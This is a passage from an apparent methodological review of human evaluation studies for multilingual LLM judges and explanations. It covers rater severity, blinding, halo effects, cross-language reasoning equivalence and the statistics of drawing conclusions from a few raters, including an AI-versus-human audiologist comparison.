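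|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3 | 3.0 / 2.3 | 3.0 / 2.6 | 2.9 / 2.7 |
| Japanese | 1 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.7 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 2.9 |
| Spanish | 2 | 2.2 / 2.3 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.3 |
| Bengali | 1 | 1.6 / 2.6 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.8 |
| Hindi | 1 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| Indonesian | 4 | 2.2 / 2.1 | 3.0 / 2.9 | 3.0 / 2.9 |
| Korean | 2 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 3.0 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| Portuguese | 1 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 2.7 / 2.4 | 2.7 / 2.3 |
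| Vietnamese | 2 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 2.9 |
| Albanian | 1 | 1.8 / 2.0 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Javanese | 1 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.7 / 2.7 |
| Telugu | 1 | 2.5 / 2.6 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 2.5 / 2.4 |

Unlike preferences, these scores also show how good the traces seemed in absolute terms. The Hindi rater gave mR3's traces an average of 2.9 and Qwen3's an average of 1.1, so that rater found mR3's traces good as well as better than Qwen3's.

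Anugraha and colleagues do not report hiding the models' names, shuffling the traces or measuring agreement between raters. Even if the names were hidden, raters could have told the models apart by style. In the published Chinese and Korean examples, both models' traces open with the same words, which the researchers supplied to keep the models in the right language, but mR3 then sets out its reasoning under numbered headings while Qwen3 writes plain paragraphs. A rater who worked out which model was new might have scored it more generously.

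### How raters use the scale

Single scores also reflect how strict each rater is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) separates strictness from quality with a Rasch model, a type of statistical model from educational testing. The study applies it to scores for summaries, but it would suit traces too:

log(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the text and ρ is the rater's severity. The term δ is higher for qualities on which high scores are hard to get, and τ_c is the threshold between score c and the next score up.

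Suppose θ = 1 for a trace, δ = 0, and the two thresholds on a three-point scale are −1 and 1. A lenient rater with ρ = −1 would give the trace a 3 about 72% of the time, and the average score would be 2.7. A strict rater with ρ = 1 would give it a 3 about 21% of the time, and the average would be 2.0. The 0.7-point difference between these averages is as large as the gap between mR3 and Qwen3 on factual correctness.

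Rater severity alone can't explain mR3's lead, because the same raters scored both models. In the raters' own languages, mR3 had the higher factual average in ten of the twelve and tied in the other two. Its logical average was higher in eleven and lower in Telugu. If each language counts as one vote, a sign test gives p ≈ 0.002 for facts and p ≈ 0.006 for logic. This language-by-language comparison is better evidence than the overall averages, provided that raters didn't favour the model they knew to be new.

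Scores can't be compared between languages because the raters may differ in severity. For factual correctness, Qwen3 averaged 3.0 in Chinese and 1.1 in Hindi. The model may be much worse at reasoning in Hindi, or the one Hindi rater may have been strict. A Rasch model could separate these explanations only if the Chinese and Hindi raters had scored some of the same traces, or if someone had rated traces in both languages.

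A very lenient rater can also hide a real difference. A rater with ρ = −3 would average 2.95 for the trace described above and 2.71 for a clearly worse one (θ = −1), while a rater with ρ = 0 would average 2.4 and 1.6. This kind of ceiling could explain the perfect factual scores that both models received in Chinese, or the traces may have contained no errors.

The formula above also assumes that all raters share the same thresholds, so it does not describe someone who avoids the ends of the scale. The Javanese rater gave all of mR3's Javanese traces a 2 for both qualities. This was probably not such a habit, because the same person's average of 2.7 for the English traces must have included many 3s.

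Model judges can differ from people in severity too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated the severity of nine language models that labelled online comments for hatefulness, and placed them on a scale derived from human ratings. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater.

### Cultural fit in the comments

Neither of mR3's scales covers cultural nuance, which came up only in raters' free comments. Several raters said they preferred traces in their own language to English ones, which Anugraha and colleagues take as a sign of better nuance and cultural fit. Raters often found Chinese traces better on prompts about Chinese history or culture because the traces were more fluent, used more precise words and sounded less procedural.

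One published example involves a violent story about two friends who turn out to be descended from rival Chinese dynasties. According to the researchers, mR3's Chinese trace mentioned a possible bias against Chinese minorities and its English trace did not. But the English trace identified a slur against Japanese people in the same story, so the example does not clearly favour either language.

Comments can reveal qualities that the researchers did not think to ask about, but they are hard to count. A rater who wrote nothing about culture may have noticed no difference or may have had nothing to add. A third scale for cultural nuance would have produced an answer from all 20 raters.

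### Do two traces use the same reasoning?

A model asked the same question in English and Spanish may give the same answer for different reasons. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) developed automatic measures of this difference and tested them against human judgement. One measure, structural similarity, matches the two reasoning traces step by step. Another scores how similar the entire responses are in meaning.

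Annotators saw an English question, its correct answer, and two traces by Claude Opus 4.6 that both reached that answer. One trace was in English and the other in Chinese or Spanish. Annotators recorded three things:

1. Equivalence: is the reasoning the same (2 points), partially different (1) or substantially different (0)?
2. Type of difference: is it in the wording, the size of the steps, missing content, the strategy, the order, or something else?
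3. Importance: would the difference change what a reviewer concludes when using the trace to check the answer?

The guide told annotators to ignore differences that came only from translation, and not to judge which trace was better. The researchers kept all similarity scores in a hidden key and randomly labelled the traces A and B.

Each language pair had 60 items and its own four annotators, unpaid volunteers with native or professional proficiency in both languages. All four first labelled a shared calibration subset and met to settle unclear cases. They then worked alone, and at least two of them labelled each item.

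The researchers divided the available pairs into low, medium and high on both measures, then sampled from all nine combinations. If they had used only pairs with high whole-response similarity, that measure would have varied too little to reveal any correlation.

| | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's α) | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Average equivalence, from 0 to 2 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
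| Correlation with structural similarity | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with similarity of step order | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with whole-response similarity | −0.07 | 0.03 |

Annotators' judgements correlated moderately with structural similarity but not with whole-response similarity. The difference between the two correlations was significant in both language pairs (p = 0.007). In one multiple-choice item, one trace ruled out each wrong option in turn, while the other identified the right option directly. Annotators unanimously rated the reasoning as substantially different. GPT-5.6, which rated the English–Chinese pairs using the same guide, rated the reasoning as the same and never used the lowest rating.

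A preference question would not have revealed this. Raters might well have called those two traces equally good, and that tie would have looked the same as a tie between two traces with identical reasoning.

Disagreement between annotators makes the correlations look weaker than they are. Dividing each one by the square root of the reliability of the average rating corrects for this:

English–Chinese: 0.371 / √0.61 ≈ 0.47

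English–Spanish: 0.44 / √0.81 ≈ 0.49

The Chinese ratings may be less reliable partly because the annotators rushed. With 60 items and at least two labels for each, the four annotators labelled an average of at least 30 items each. Sun and colleagues say the work took each English–Chinese annotator under 30 minutes, which is less than a minute per item to read two traces and fill in three fields. The English–Spanish annotators took up to 90 minutes.

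The study covers only one model's traces, and its authors present it as support for their automatic results rather than as independent proof. They do not report the answers to the third question, which matters most to anyone who relies on a trace to check an answer.

### Blinding fails when the languages differ

Random labels can hide which trace came first or which model wrote it, but annotators can tell which one is in Spanish. This matters less when they are asked whether the traces are equivalent, because an annotator who prefers Spanish can't pick the Spanish trace. An annotator who expects languages to differ might still see more differences than there are.

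The study shows little sign that comparing traces in different languages affected the equivalence ratings. Both groups of annotators also labelled the same 12 English-only pairs. Average equivalence was 1.36 in one group and 1.31 in the other, close to the averages for mixed-language pairs. However, 12 pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the researchers included them to check that the two groups applied the same standard.

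Letting raters see a trace's language is a more serious problem when the evaluation compares languages. The raters in *MR3* could see which traces were in English. The Spanish raters gave Spanish traces a higher average factual score than English ones (2.9 to 2.4), while the Javanese rater scored English traces higher than Javanese ones (2.7 to 2.0). These gaps could reflect the quality of the traces or the raters' beliefs about which language the models handle best.

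Translating one trace would hide its original language but could damage it. In a separate check of mR3's training data, raters scored traces written in English, traces written in their own language, and traces translated into it from English. The average factual scores were 2.97, 2.87 and 2.78, and the average logical scores were 2.81, 2.72 and 2.64. The differences are small, but a Spanish rater noticed that translated traces sometimes confused the model's role with that of the assistant it was judging. Raters comparing a translation with an original would blame the model for the translator's mistakes. Translating both traces into a third language would be fairer, but could remove the cultural nuance that native speakers are there to judge.

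Researchers could also ask Spanish speakers to score the Spanish traces and English speakers to score the English ones, without telling either group about the comparison. Raters could not then favour a language, but if one group were stricter, its language would look worse. Bilingual raters avoid that problem because each person scores both languages. Using them seems best, with some single-language pairs included as a check.

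### Which verdict does the rationale support?

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 judge models compare pairs of responses in seven languages and explain each verdict. An automatic classifier then read each rationale and inferred whether it favoured response A, response B or a tie. To check the classifier's reliability, the researchers had people do the same task in English, Norwegian and Urdu.

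The annotators saw only the rationale, without the instruction or the responses, and chose A, B, "Tie" or "Can't tell". They had to report the preference the text expressed, even if they doubted its claims. For example, they had to choose B if the rationale said "A contains a factual error; B has none". They could also flag reasoning that contradicted the stated conclusion.

Each language had two annotators and 155 rationales, 130 written by judge models and 25 written by people as a control. Both annotators labelled 45 of the model-written rationales and split the rest. The annotators were native speakers for Norwegian and Urdu, and fluent but not native speakers for English. They were also study authors and knew what was being tested, but because the responses were hidden, they had little chance to favour a particular result.

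| Language | Agreement between annotators (45 rationales) | Cohen's κ | Agreement with classifier (130 rationales) | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.1% | 0.87 | 70.8% | 0.57 |
| Norwegian | 88.9% | 0.84 | 68.5% | 0.54 |
| Urdu | 95.6% | 0.92 | 76.9% | 0.63 |
| All | 91.9% | 0.88 | 72.1% | 0.58 |

Annotators agreed far more often here than in the equivalence study, probably because they only had to report what a short text said. The differences between languages are slight. Urdu's lead over Norwegian comes from three rationales.

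Annotators chose "Can't tell" for 7.7% of the model-written rationales (30 of 390). In their notes, they cited ungrammatical text in Norwegian and Urdu. The guidelines also required this answer when a rationale left a trade-off unresolved, such as "A is more detailed; B is more concise". Eight of the 11 disagreements involved "Can't tell", so the annotators rarely disagreed about which response a rationale favoured. They flagged contradictory reasoning in only 1.8% of cases.

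The classifier had no "Can't tell" option, so those 30 rationales count as mismatches regardless of its output. Excluding them raises its agreement with the annotators from 72% to 78%. Agreement also varied by judge, from 54% for rationales by Qwen3-32B to 95% for those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, although each figure is based on fewer than 40 rationales. A ranking of judges based on the classifier could therefore partly reflect how accurately it classifies each judge's prose.

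The classifier did worst in Yoruba, where it labelled 13 human-written rationales as favouring A even though all of them stated that "Response B is the best in every respect". Mikhailov and colleagues left Yoruba out of both the classifier's overall results and the human check, so the study does not show how clear the models' explanations were in that language.

Unlike a preference between two rationales, verdict recovery tests whether a rationale supports its own verdict. It does not test whether the verdict is right. Annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales for wrong verdicts and 85% of those for correct ones, so the rationales supported wrong verdicts about as clearly as correct ones.

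### What each question leaves out

Many Japanese people find it rude to say *gokurō-sama* to a superior, because bosses traditionally use the phrase to thank their staff. Suppose a judge model compares two Japanese emails thanking a boss and picks the second. Its rationale, written in Japanese, is that *gokurō-sama* is a respectful way to thank a superior.

An annotator asked to identify the verdict would answer "the second email", and the data would not record the mistake. An annotator judging equivalence would call the reasoning the same if the model's English trace made the same claim. A rater using mR3's scales could still give a logical score of 3, and should lower the factual score only if they treat etiquette as a matter of fact.

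The three questions don't cover whether the explanation's own Japanese sounds natural or which of two explanations a reader would prefer. A three-point scale is often too coarse to show that preference. The four Indonesian raters gave mR3's Indonesian and English traces the same averages, 3.0 for facts and 2.9 for logic. In comments, however, Indonesian raters described the Indonesian traces as more fluent or more detailed. A direct comparison would have shown how often raters preferred the Indonesian traces.

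## Whether sub-dimensions add information to an overall judgement

A question about cultural nuance adds information only if raters answer it separately from the other questions. A rater who likes one rationale may favour it on every question, even where it is no better. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) credits the original definition to Edward Thorndike's 1920 work.

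If a halo effect makes the answers to any two of k questions correlate at r, the k answers together hold about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) uncorrelated answers. Five answers hold about as much information as 5 / 4.6 ≈ 1.1 uncorrelated answers when r = 0.9, and 5 / 2.2 ≈ 2.3 when r = 0.3.

A high correlation does not prove a halo effect, though. A model that knows a proverb well will often get both its meaning and its tone right, so even a perfect rater would tend to favour the same rationale on both.

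### Seven questions about the same pair

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes an answer from documents found by a search engine. For each of 65 topics, they used three answers written by people and three by GPT-4o, each about 250 words long. Each set of three contained a bulleted list, an essay and a news article.

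The study recruited 420 raters whose main language was English. Five raters judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, which made 47,320 judgements. They could give a neutral answer to every question except the one about overall quality.

| Dimension | Which response... | α, all raters | α, weakest raters removed | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical correctness | better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
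| Logical coherence | is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Stylistic coherence | is more consistent in style? | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Broad coverage | covers more aspects? | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Deep coverage | gives more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Internal consistency | better explains how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Overall quality | is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 | – |

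The fourth column excludes the roughly one quarter of raters whom a statistical model scored as least competent. Those scores depend largely on how well raters agree with each other, so excluding the lowest scorers was bound to raise α.

Raters agreed more about coverage than about overall quality. Part of the gap may be because the overall question had no neutral option, so a rater with no preference had to guess. About a fifth of the pairs were so close that most questions produced no majority. When three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs, they couldn't agree either, but they chose the neutral option more often than the raters did.

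The correlations in the last column are Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of judgements rank everything in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Between pairs of the six sub-dimensions, τ ranged from 0.18 (broad coverage and logical coherence) to 0.57 (broad and deep coverage). Gienapp and colleagues conclude that raters could tell the dimensions apart.

Low correlations can also come from careless answers. The raters took an average of 25 minutes for 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair. At the speed the researchers call fast reading (120 words in 20 seconds), reading the two texts would take about 83 seconds, which leaves about 17 seconds to answer seven questions.

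A rough correction for this noise uses the reliability of five combined votes, 5α / (1 + 4α). With all raters included, this is about 0.66 for each coverage question and 0.52 for logical coherence:

Broad and deep coverage: 0.57 / 0.66 ≈ 0.86

Broad coverage and logical coherence: 0.18 / √(0.66 × 0.52) ≈ 0.31

The formula was designed for ordinary correlations, not for τ, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that the two coverage questions measured nearly the same thing, but that these raters treated covering more aspects and being easier to follow as different qualities. A strong halo effect would have raised both figures.

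The sub-dimensions also helped explain the results. Gienapp and colleagues converted the judgements into grades from 1 to 6. Bulleted lists averaged 4.1 for overall quality, compared with 3.4 for essays and 3.1 for news articles. The gap was much wider on logical coherence, where lists averaged 4.8, essays 2.9 and news articles 2.8, but lists and essays both averaged 3.6 on internal consistency. People apparently preferred lists mainly because they were easier to follow. The sub-dimensions were less informative when GPT-4o's answers were compared with people's, because GPT-4o had the higher average on all seven.

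Ratings on individual dimensions correlate much more strongly with overall ratings when researchers average the scores for each model first. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with seven models. Across individual conversations, overall satisfaction correlated at 0.63 with naturalness and 0.78 with how effectively the model did the task. Across the seven model averages, the weakest correlation between a dimension and overall satisfaction was 0.95. Better models tend to score higher on every dimension, so model averages can make dimensions look redundant even when they differ within individual conversations.

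### The missing question about facts

Gienapp and colleagues left factual correctness and consistency with outside sources out of their seven questions because raters would have had to compare each response closely with its documents. The question about which response "better answers the query" doesn't measure correctness, since a false answer can address the query directly.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had one group of annotators mark specific types of error in models' outputs and another judge overall quality by their own standards. The overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. Factual grounding is therefore worth rating separately, even though it takes the most work to judge.

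Using two groups also prevents one kind of halo effect. The raters who mark errors have not given an overall score, so they feel no pressure to make their error marks agree with one. They may still form a general impression as they read.

### Asking a model one question at a time

If a halo came from answering several questions in a row, asking each one separately should weaken it. Gienapp and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, which judged 377 pairs in both orders. It answered all seven questions together in one version and each in a separate prompt in the other.

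Separate prompts made the model's answers more alike across dimensions, raising the average correlation between one dimension and the others from about 0.74 to 0.81. The researchers suggest that the whole list had shown the model that the questions were meant to differ. Separate prompts also made the model's verdicts more consistent on most dimensions, but agreement with the human judgements never exceeded an α of 0.16 in either version.

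The experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, and did not include people, who remember the previous question even when it is no longer on the screen. The experiment still gives a reason to show raters all the definitions before they start.

### Truth and richness in answers about Igbo culture

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 59 questions about subjects such as proverbs, food and funerals. The models answered in two to four sentences, in English or in Igbo, which about 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak. One linguist, a native speaker, scored 1,415 answers one at a time without seeing the models' names.

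| Quality | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity (truth) | Completely accurate and culturally specific | Partly accurate or surface-level | Wrong, invented or blank |
| Representational richness | Rich, nuanced, culturally grounded | Basic or vague detail | No meaningful cultural content |
| Linguistic quality | Fluent and grammatical | Understandable despite errors | Mostly unintelligible or in the wrong language |
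| Pragmatic proficiency | Fully appropriate to the context | Partly appropriate | Off-topic or unsuitable |

The scores for truth and richness were identical for every answer. Uzor and colleagues argue that this reflects the nature of cultural knowledge and not a redundant rubric. Each question concerns a specific cultural fact. If an answer gets that fact wrong, any further detail builds on the error and can't count as depth. An answer would then have to be true before it could earn points for richness.

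This could explain why wrong answers got 0 for richness. Most answers were wrong, and the published averages imply that at least 1,300 of the 1,415 (92%) scored 0 on both qualities.

The argument does not explain why accurate answers were always rich. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, got 2 points for truth on 46 of its 177 answers (26.0%). All 46 must also have got 2 for richness, although answers were supposed to be no longer than four sentences. If accuracy is a gate, passing it should only make richness possible. One Igbo proverb in the study means that people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. An answer that stated only this would be accurate but sparse, and should score 2 for truth and 1 for richness.

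The seven models other than Gemini averaged 1.49 for linguistic quality but only 0.05 for truth. A linguist who simply liked or disliked whole answers would not have rated the language so highly in answers that were so often wrong. A weaker halo effect could still explain the match.

The rubric's wording is a more likely cause. Full marks for truth require an answer to be "culturally specific", and a "surface-level" answer gets only 1. A correct but sparse answer would therefore lose a point for truth as well as for richness, so the linguist may have given the same score for both by applying the rubric faithfully.

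The fourth score may also have added little. For the three models whose share of fully accurate answers appears in the paper, half the linguistic average plus that share comes very close to the pragmatic average:

| Model | Half of linguistic average | Share fully accurate | Sum | Actual pragmatic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.997 | 0.260 | 1.257 | 1.260 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.023 | 1.023 | 1.023 |
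| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.969 | 0.034 | 1.003 | 1.006 |

The averages are what we would expect if the linguist gave fluent answers 1 point for pragmatic proficiency, and a second point if they were also fully accurate. They don't prove that this happened, but the four scores may have recorded only two judgements, whether the answer was fluent and whether it was right.

Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that using only one rater makes their conclusions about truth and richness less certain. A second linguist would help show whether the match came from one person's habit, but two people following the same overlapping definitions could easily produce the same match.

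### When criteria only seem to disagree

When one system wins on some criteria and another wins overall, it does not necessarily mean that the criteria added information. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025), which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, shows this. The study compared three kinds of explanation of why a model was unsure whether a claim was true. One came from an ordinary prompt. The other two came from versions of CLUE, which first finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict. The "span" version lists these phrases in the prompt, and the "steering" version also directs the model's attention to them as it writes.

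Twelve native English speakers each ranked the three explanations for 10 claims, out of a total of 40 claims and 120 explanations. The explanations had neutral labels and appeared in random order. Participants ranked them on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality. Half the claims came from DRUID, whose evidence includes long web articles, and half from HealthVer, which uses short extracts from scientific abstracts.

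Each cell gives the average rank of the span version, then that of the steering version. Lower is better.

| Criterion | All claims | DRUID | HealthVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.89 / 1.87 | 1.92 / 1.77 | 1.87 / 1.97 |
| Coverage | 1.78 / 1.76 | 1.75 / 1.62 | 1.80 / 1.90 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.91 / 1.83 | 1.98 / 1.68 | 1.83 / 1.98 |
| Consistency | 1.78 / 1.82 | 1.75 / 1.62 | 1.82 / 2.02 |
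| Overall quality | 1.91 / 1.93 | 1.90 / 1.82 | 1.92 / 2.03 |

Across all claims, the steering version led on helpfulness, coverage and non-redundancy, while the span version led on consistency and overall quality. The span version's lead in overall quality was only two rank positions across 120 rankings, so one participant could have erased it by moving one explanation from third place to first.

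The disagreement between criteria also disappears within each set of claims. The steering version led on all five criteria for DRUID, and the span version led on all five for HealthVer. The criteria seemed to disagree only because averaging across the two sets combined opposite results in slightly different proportions. A halo effect would produce such uniform results, although each version may really have been better on all five criteria for one type of evidence.

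CLUE also came first slightly less often for overall quality (68% of the time) than for the four separate criteria (72% to 76%). Two of the three explanations came from versions of CLUE, so it would have come first about 67% of the time by chance. Participants agreed very little about overall quality. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.002 and 0.158 in the study's four groups.

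Sun and colleagues adapted their criteria from *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), which also found that different systems led on different criteria. One system led on coverage and overall quality, and another on non-redundancy and non-contradiction. However, the lead on non-redundancy was only 0.04 of a rank, and agreement between raters on non-contradiction was worse than chance (α = −0.1). Researchers should therefore check that a disagreement between criteria is larger than the noise before they try to explain it.

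### Predicting the overall choice

Another check is to predict the overall choice from the sub-dimensions. Huo and colleagues did this in *SpeechCritic* for the recordings, not for the rationales. Three Japanese listeners had judged each pair of recordings overall and on the five dimensions that the speech judges also assess. For each dimension, Huo and colleagues subtracted the votes for B from the votes for A and divided by three. They added the five results with equal weight.

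Suppose three listeners compare A and B. Two prefer A's voice and one calls a tie. All three prefer A's timing. One prefers B's emotion and the other two call a tie. All three call a tie on the rest. The sum is 0.67 + 1 − 0.33 = 1.33, which favours A.

The researchers used a logistic model to predict the overall choice from the sum across dimensions, and tested it on comparisons not used to fit it. It matched the majority's choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons. Weighting the dimensions differently did not help (92.1%). For Spanish recordings, on which listeners agreed less, the equal-weight model matched the majority's choice in 82.6% of 293 comparisons.

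The listeners picked an overall winner first, so some may have chosen answers on the five dimensions to justify it. Their instructions warned that the winner could lose on a dimension, and about 55% of the dimension judgements were ties, so they did not simply copy the overall choice five times. But copying it on one dimension could be enough to decide which answer the sum favoured. The same three people supplied both the dimension judgements and the overall choice these were used to predict. Using one group's judgements to predict another group's choice would be a stricter test.

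The sub-dimensions would add information even if they predicted the overall choice perfectly. One recording may win because of its accent and another because of its timing, and the overall choice alone would not distinguish the two cases. High accuracy suggests that the five dimensions leave out little that matters to listeners. Huo and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that listeners decide by adding up the dimensions.

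The result may not carry over to rationales. Raters preferred the SFT judge's rationales to Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall, but preferred Gemini's on communication. The numbers are small, but the overall choice in those comparisons depended on more than communication.

### Changing one quality at a time

An experiment that changes one quality and asks about another can distinguish a halo effect from qualities that really go together, which correlations and predictions cannot do. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes such a test for models, in which the model rates one attribute either with no other information or after reading that an unrelated attribute is good or bad. If the rating rises with good information or falls with bad, the model shows a halo effect.

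To test for a halo effect in ratings of rationales, a researcher could copy an explanation of a Japanese proverb and change only the proverb's date, making it wrong by several centuries. Raters should favour the original on factual grounding and call a tie on cultural nuance, because the wording is otherwise identical. If 14 of 40 raters favoured the original on nuance, 4 favoured the copy and 22 called a tie, the sign test would give p ≈ 0.03, which would be evidence that the factual error had affected the judgement of nuance. A second copy with correct facts but rude wording would test whether rudeness affects the judgement of factual grounding.

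Uzor and colleagues propose similar items for their own study, with some answers that are accurate but sparse and others that are elaborate but wrong. Including a few such pairs among the real ones would show whether a panel can distinguish accuracy from detail. The pairs would have to be believable, since an obvious mistake could lead raters to guess the purpose of the test.

### Asking the overall question first or last

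In *SpeechCritic*, the overall question came first for recordings and last for rationales. It also came last in the fact-checking study. None of these studies compared the two orders, so the choice between them is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

Asking for the overall judgement first prevents the other questions from shaping it. A rater who has just answered four questions about evidence and consistency may give those qualities more weight than usual. But a rater who has already named a winner may want the remaining answers to agree with that choice. Asking for the overall judgement last makes raters consider each quality before they decide, which is better for getting a careful verdict but worse for learning what people spontaneously prefer.

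The order of questions on the screen probably matters most for the first pair. After that, raters know which questions are coming and can think about them as they read. A researcher who wants an overall judgement that is not influenced by the sub-dimensions should collect it for every pair before showing raters the sub-dimension questions. Raters must then read every pair twice, or a second group must judge the sub-dimensions, which may be difficult when few native speakers are available.

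## Drawing conclusions from four raters: the bilingual audiologist study

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system's hearing consultations with those of human audiologists in Chinese and English. The study compares whole consultations rather than rationales, but it publishes each of its four raters' results, so readers can check how far a finding from four people extends to others.

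### The blinded comparison

The AI audiologist was OpenAI's GPT-5, given tools for reading hearing tests and a set of 19 written rules, such as checking that the patient has understood a result. Seventeen practising audiologists provided the human consultations. For each of 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English, the AI and one of the audiologists separately interviewed the same simulated patient by text.

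Four practising audiologists then scored the transcripts one at a time on 21 items covering history-taking, communication, and diagnosis and management. Two raters scored each of the 116 consultations, giving 232 ratings. Some of the four had also supplied human consultations, but nobody scored their own. The researchers removed identifying details, standardised the formatting, and never showed a rater the two consultations for a case one after the other. They paired the scores afterwards.

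On a five-point scale, the AI averaged 4.30 and the human audiologists 2.96. The AI led by 1.23 points on history-taking, 1.53 on communication, and 1.28 on diagnosis and management. Its overall score was higher in all 58 cases (p = 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰).

The AI had one advantage that adding raters would not remove. Its rules came from automated feedback on the same 21 items that the raters used, while the human audiologists never saw those items. Li and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

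| Rater | Cases with both consultations scored | Human average | AI average | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 28 | 3.62 | 4.81 | +1.19 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| R2 | 30 | 3.37 | 4.01 | +0.64 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| R3 | 26 | 2.43 | 4.77 | +2.34 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| R4 | 31 | 2.37 | 3.74 | +1.38 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

R4 scored the AI's consultations about as highly as R1 scored the human ones. The "Difference" column cancels out such differences in strictness, but it still reflects how strongly each rater preferred the AI, and R3's preference was almost four times as large as R2's.

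### Treating the raters as the sample

Each p-value in the table concerns one person, so none of them tells us about a fifth audiologist.

To learn about other audiologists, we can treat the four differences as the data. Their mean is 1.39 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the standard error is 0.71 / √4 ≈ 0.35. Four values leave three degrees of freedom, for which a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean:

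1.39 ± 3.18 × 0.354 ≈ 0.3 to 2.5

The p-value is now about 0.03. Similar audiologists would probably also favour the AI on average, but the preference could be slight or very large. The range for one new rater is even wider, about −1.1 to 3.9, so a fifth audiologist might well prefer the human consultations.

The published interval, 1.15 to 1.54, is nearly six times narrower because it was calculated with the cases as the sample. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain the difference for studies in which several doctors read the same scans. Treating the readers as fixed and the cases as random supports conclusions about new cases, but only as judged by those readers. Treating both as random extends the conclusions to new readers. They recommend treating both as random only when there are at least four readers, and ask researchers to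 state which population their conclusions cover.

The choice between treating raters as fixed and treating them as random can change a result. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers judged the quality of scans. At the full radiation dose, one method beat another on two questions when the analysis treated the observers as fixed, but neither difference was significant when it treated them as random.

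Li and colleagues also removed each rater in turn. The AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60, and every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁴, so no single rater produced the result. But each p-value still depends on treating the three remaining raters as fixed.

### Can rater and language be told apart?

The AI's lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English. R1, R2 and R4 rated consultations in both languages. R3, a native Chinese speaker, supplied 52 of the 120 Chinese ratings (43%) and none of the 112 English ones.

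Without R3, the lead in Chinese falls to about 1.3, which halves the gap between the languages. The other raters' lead is still a full point below R3's 2.34, so the language of the cases explains little of why R3 stands out. Li and colleagues say R3 may have been unusually severe, or may have noticed faults that the others missed. With only one such rater, the data can't separate these explanations.

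The remaining gap of about 0.4 points is also hard to interpret, because audiologists worked in their own languages and so different people supplied the Chinese and English consultations. The Chinese-language group may have done worse at this task.

A better design would have every rater rate in both languages and have bilingual audiologists conduct consultations in both. If some raters know only one language, each language needs several such raters.

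### When unanimous raters are too few

On 115 occasions, the same rater scored both consultations for a case. The AI scored higher on 107 of them, lower on 5 and the same on 3. Li and colleagues applied a sign test and got p < 10⁻²⁰. Like the sign test on the *SpeechCritic* judgements, this test assumes that judgements by the same person are independent.

With raters as the unit, there are only four results, all in favour of the AI. The probability that k fair coins all land the same way is 2 / 2ᵏ, which is the lowest p-value that k raters can produce:

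| Raters, all agreeing | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

Four raters can never reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test, and six can reach it only if they are unanimous. The earlier calculation gave p ≈ 0.03 with the same four raters because it also used the sizes of their differences. But it assumes that raters' preferences follow a bell curve, and four values are too few to check this.

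### A model with terms for raters and items

Averaging each rater's differences is simple but ignores that some raters judged the same cases. A mixed-effects model, the method used for PLURAL, handles both sources of variation at once. For the audiologists' scores, it could be:

score = μ + Δx + s + rx + c + dx + e

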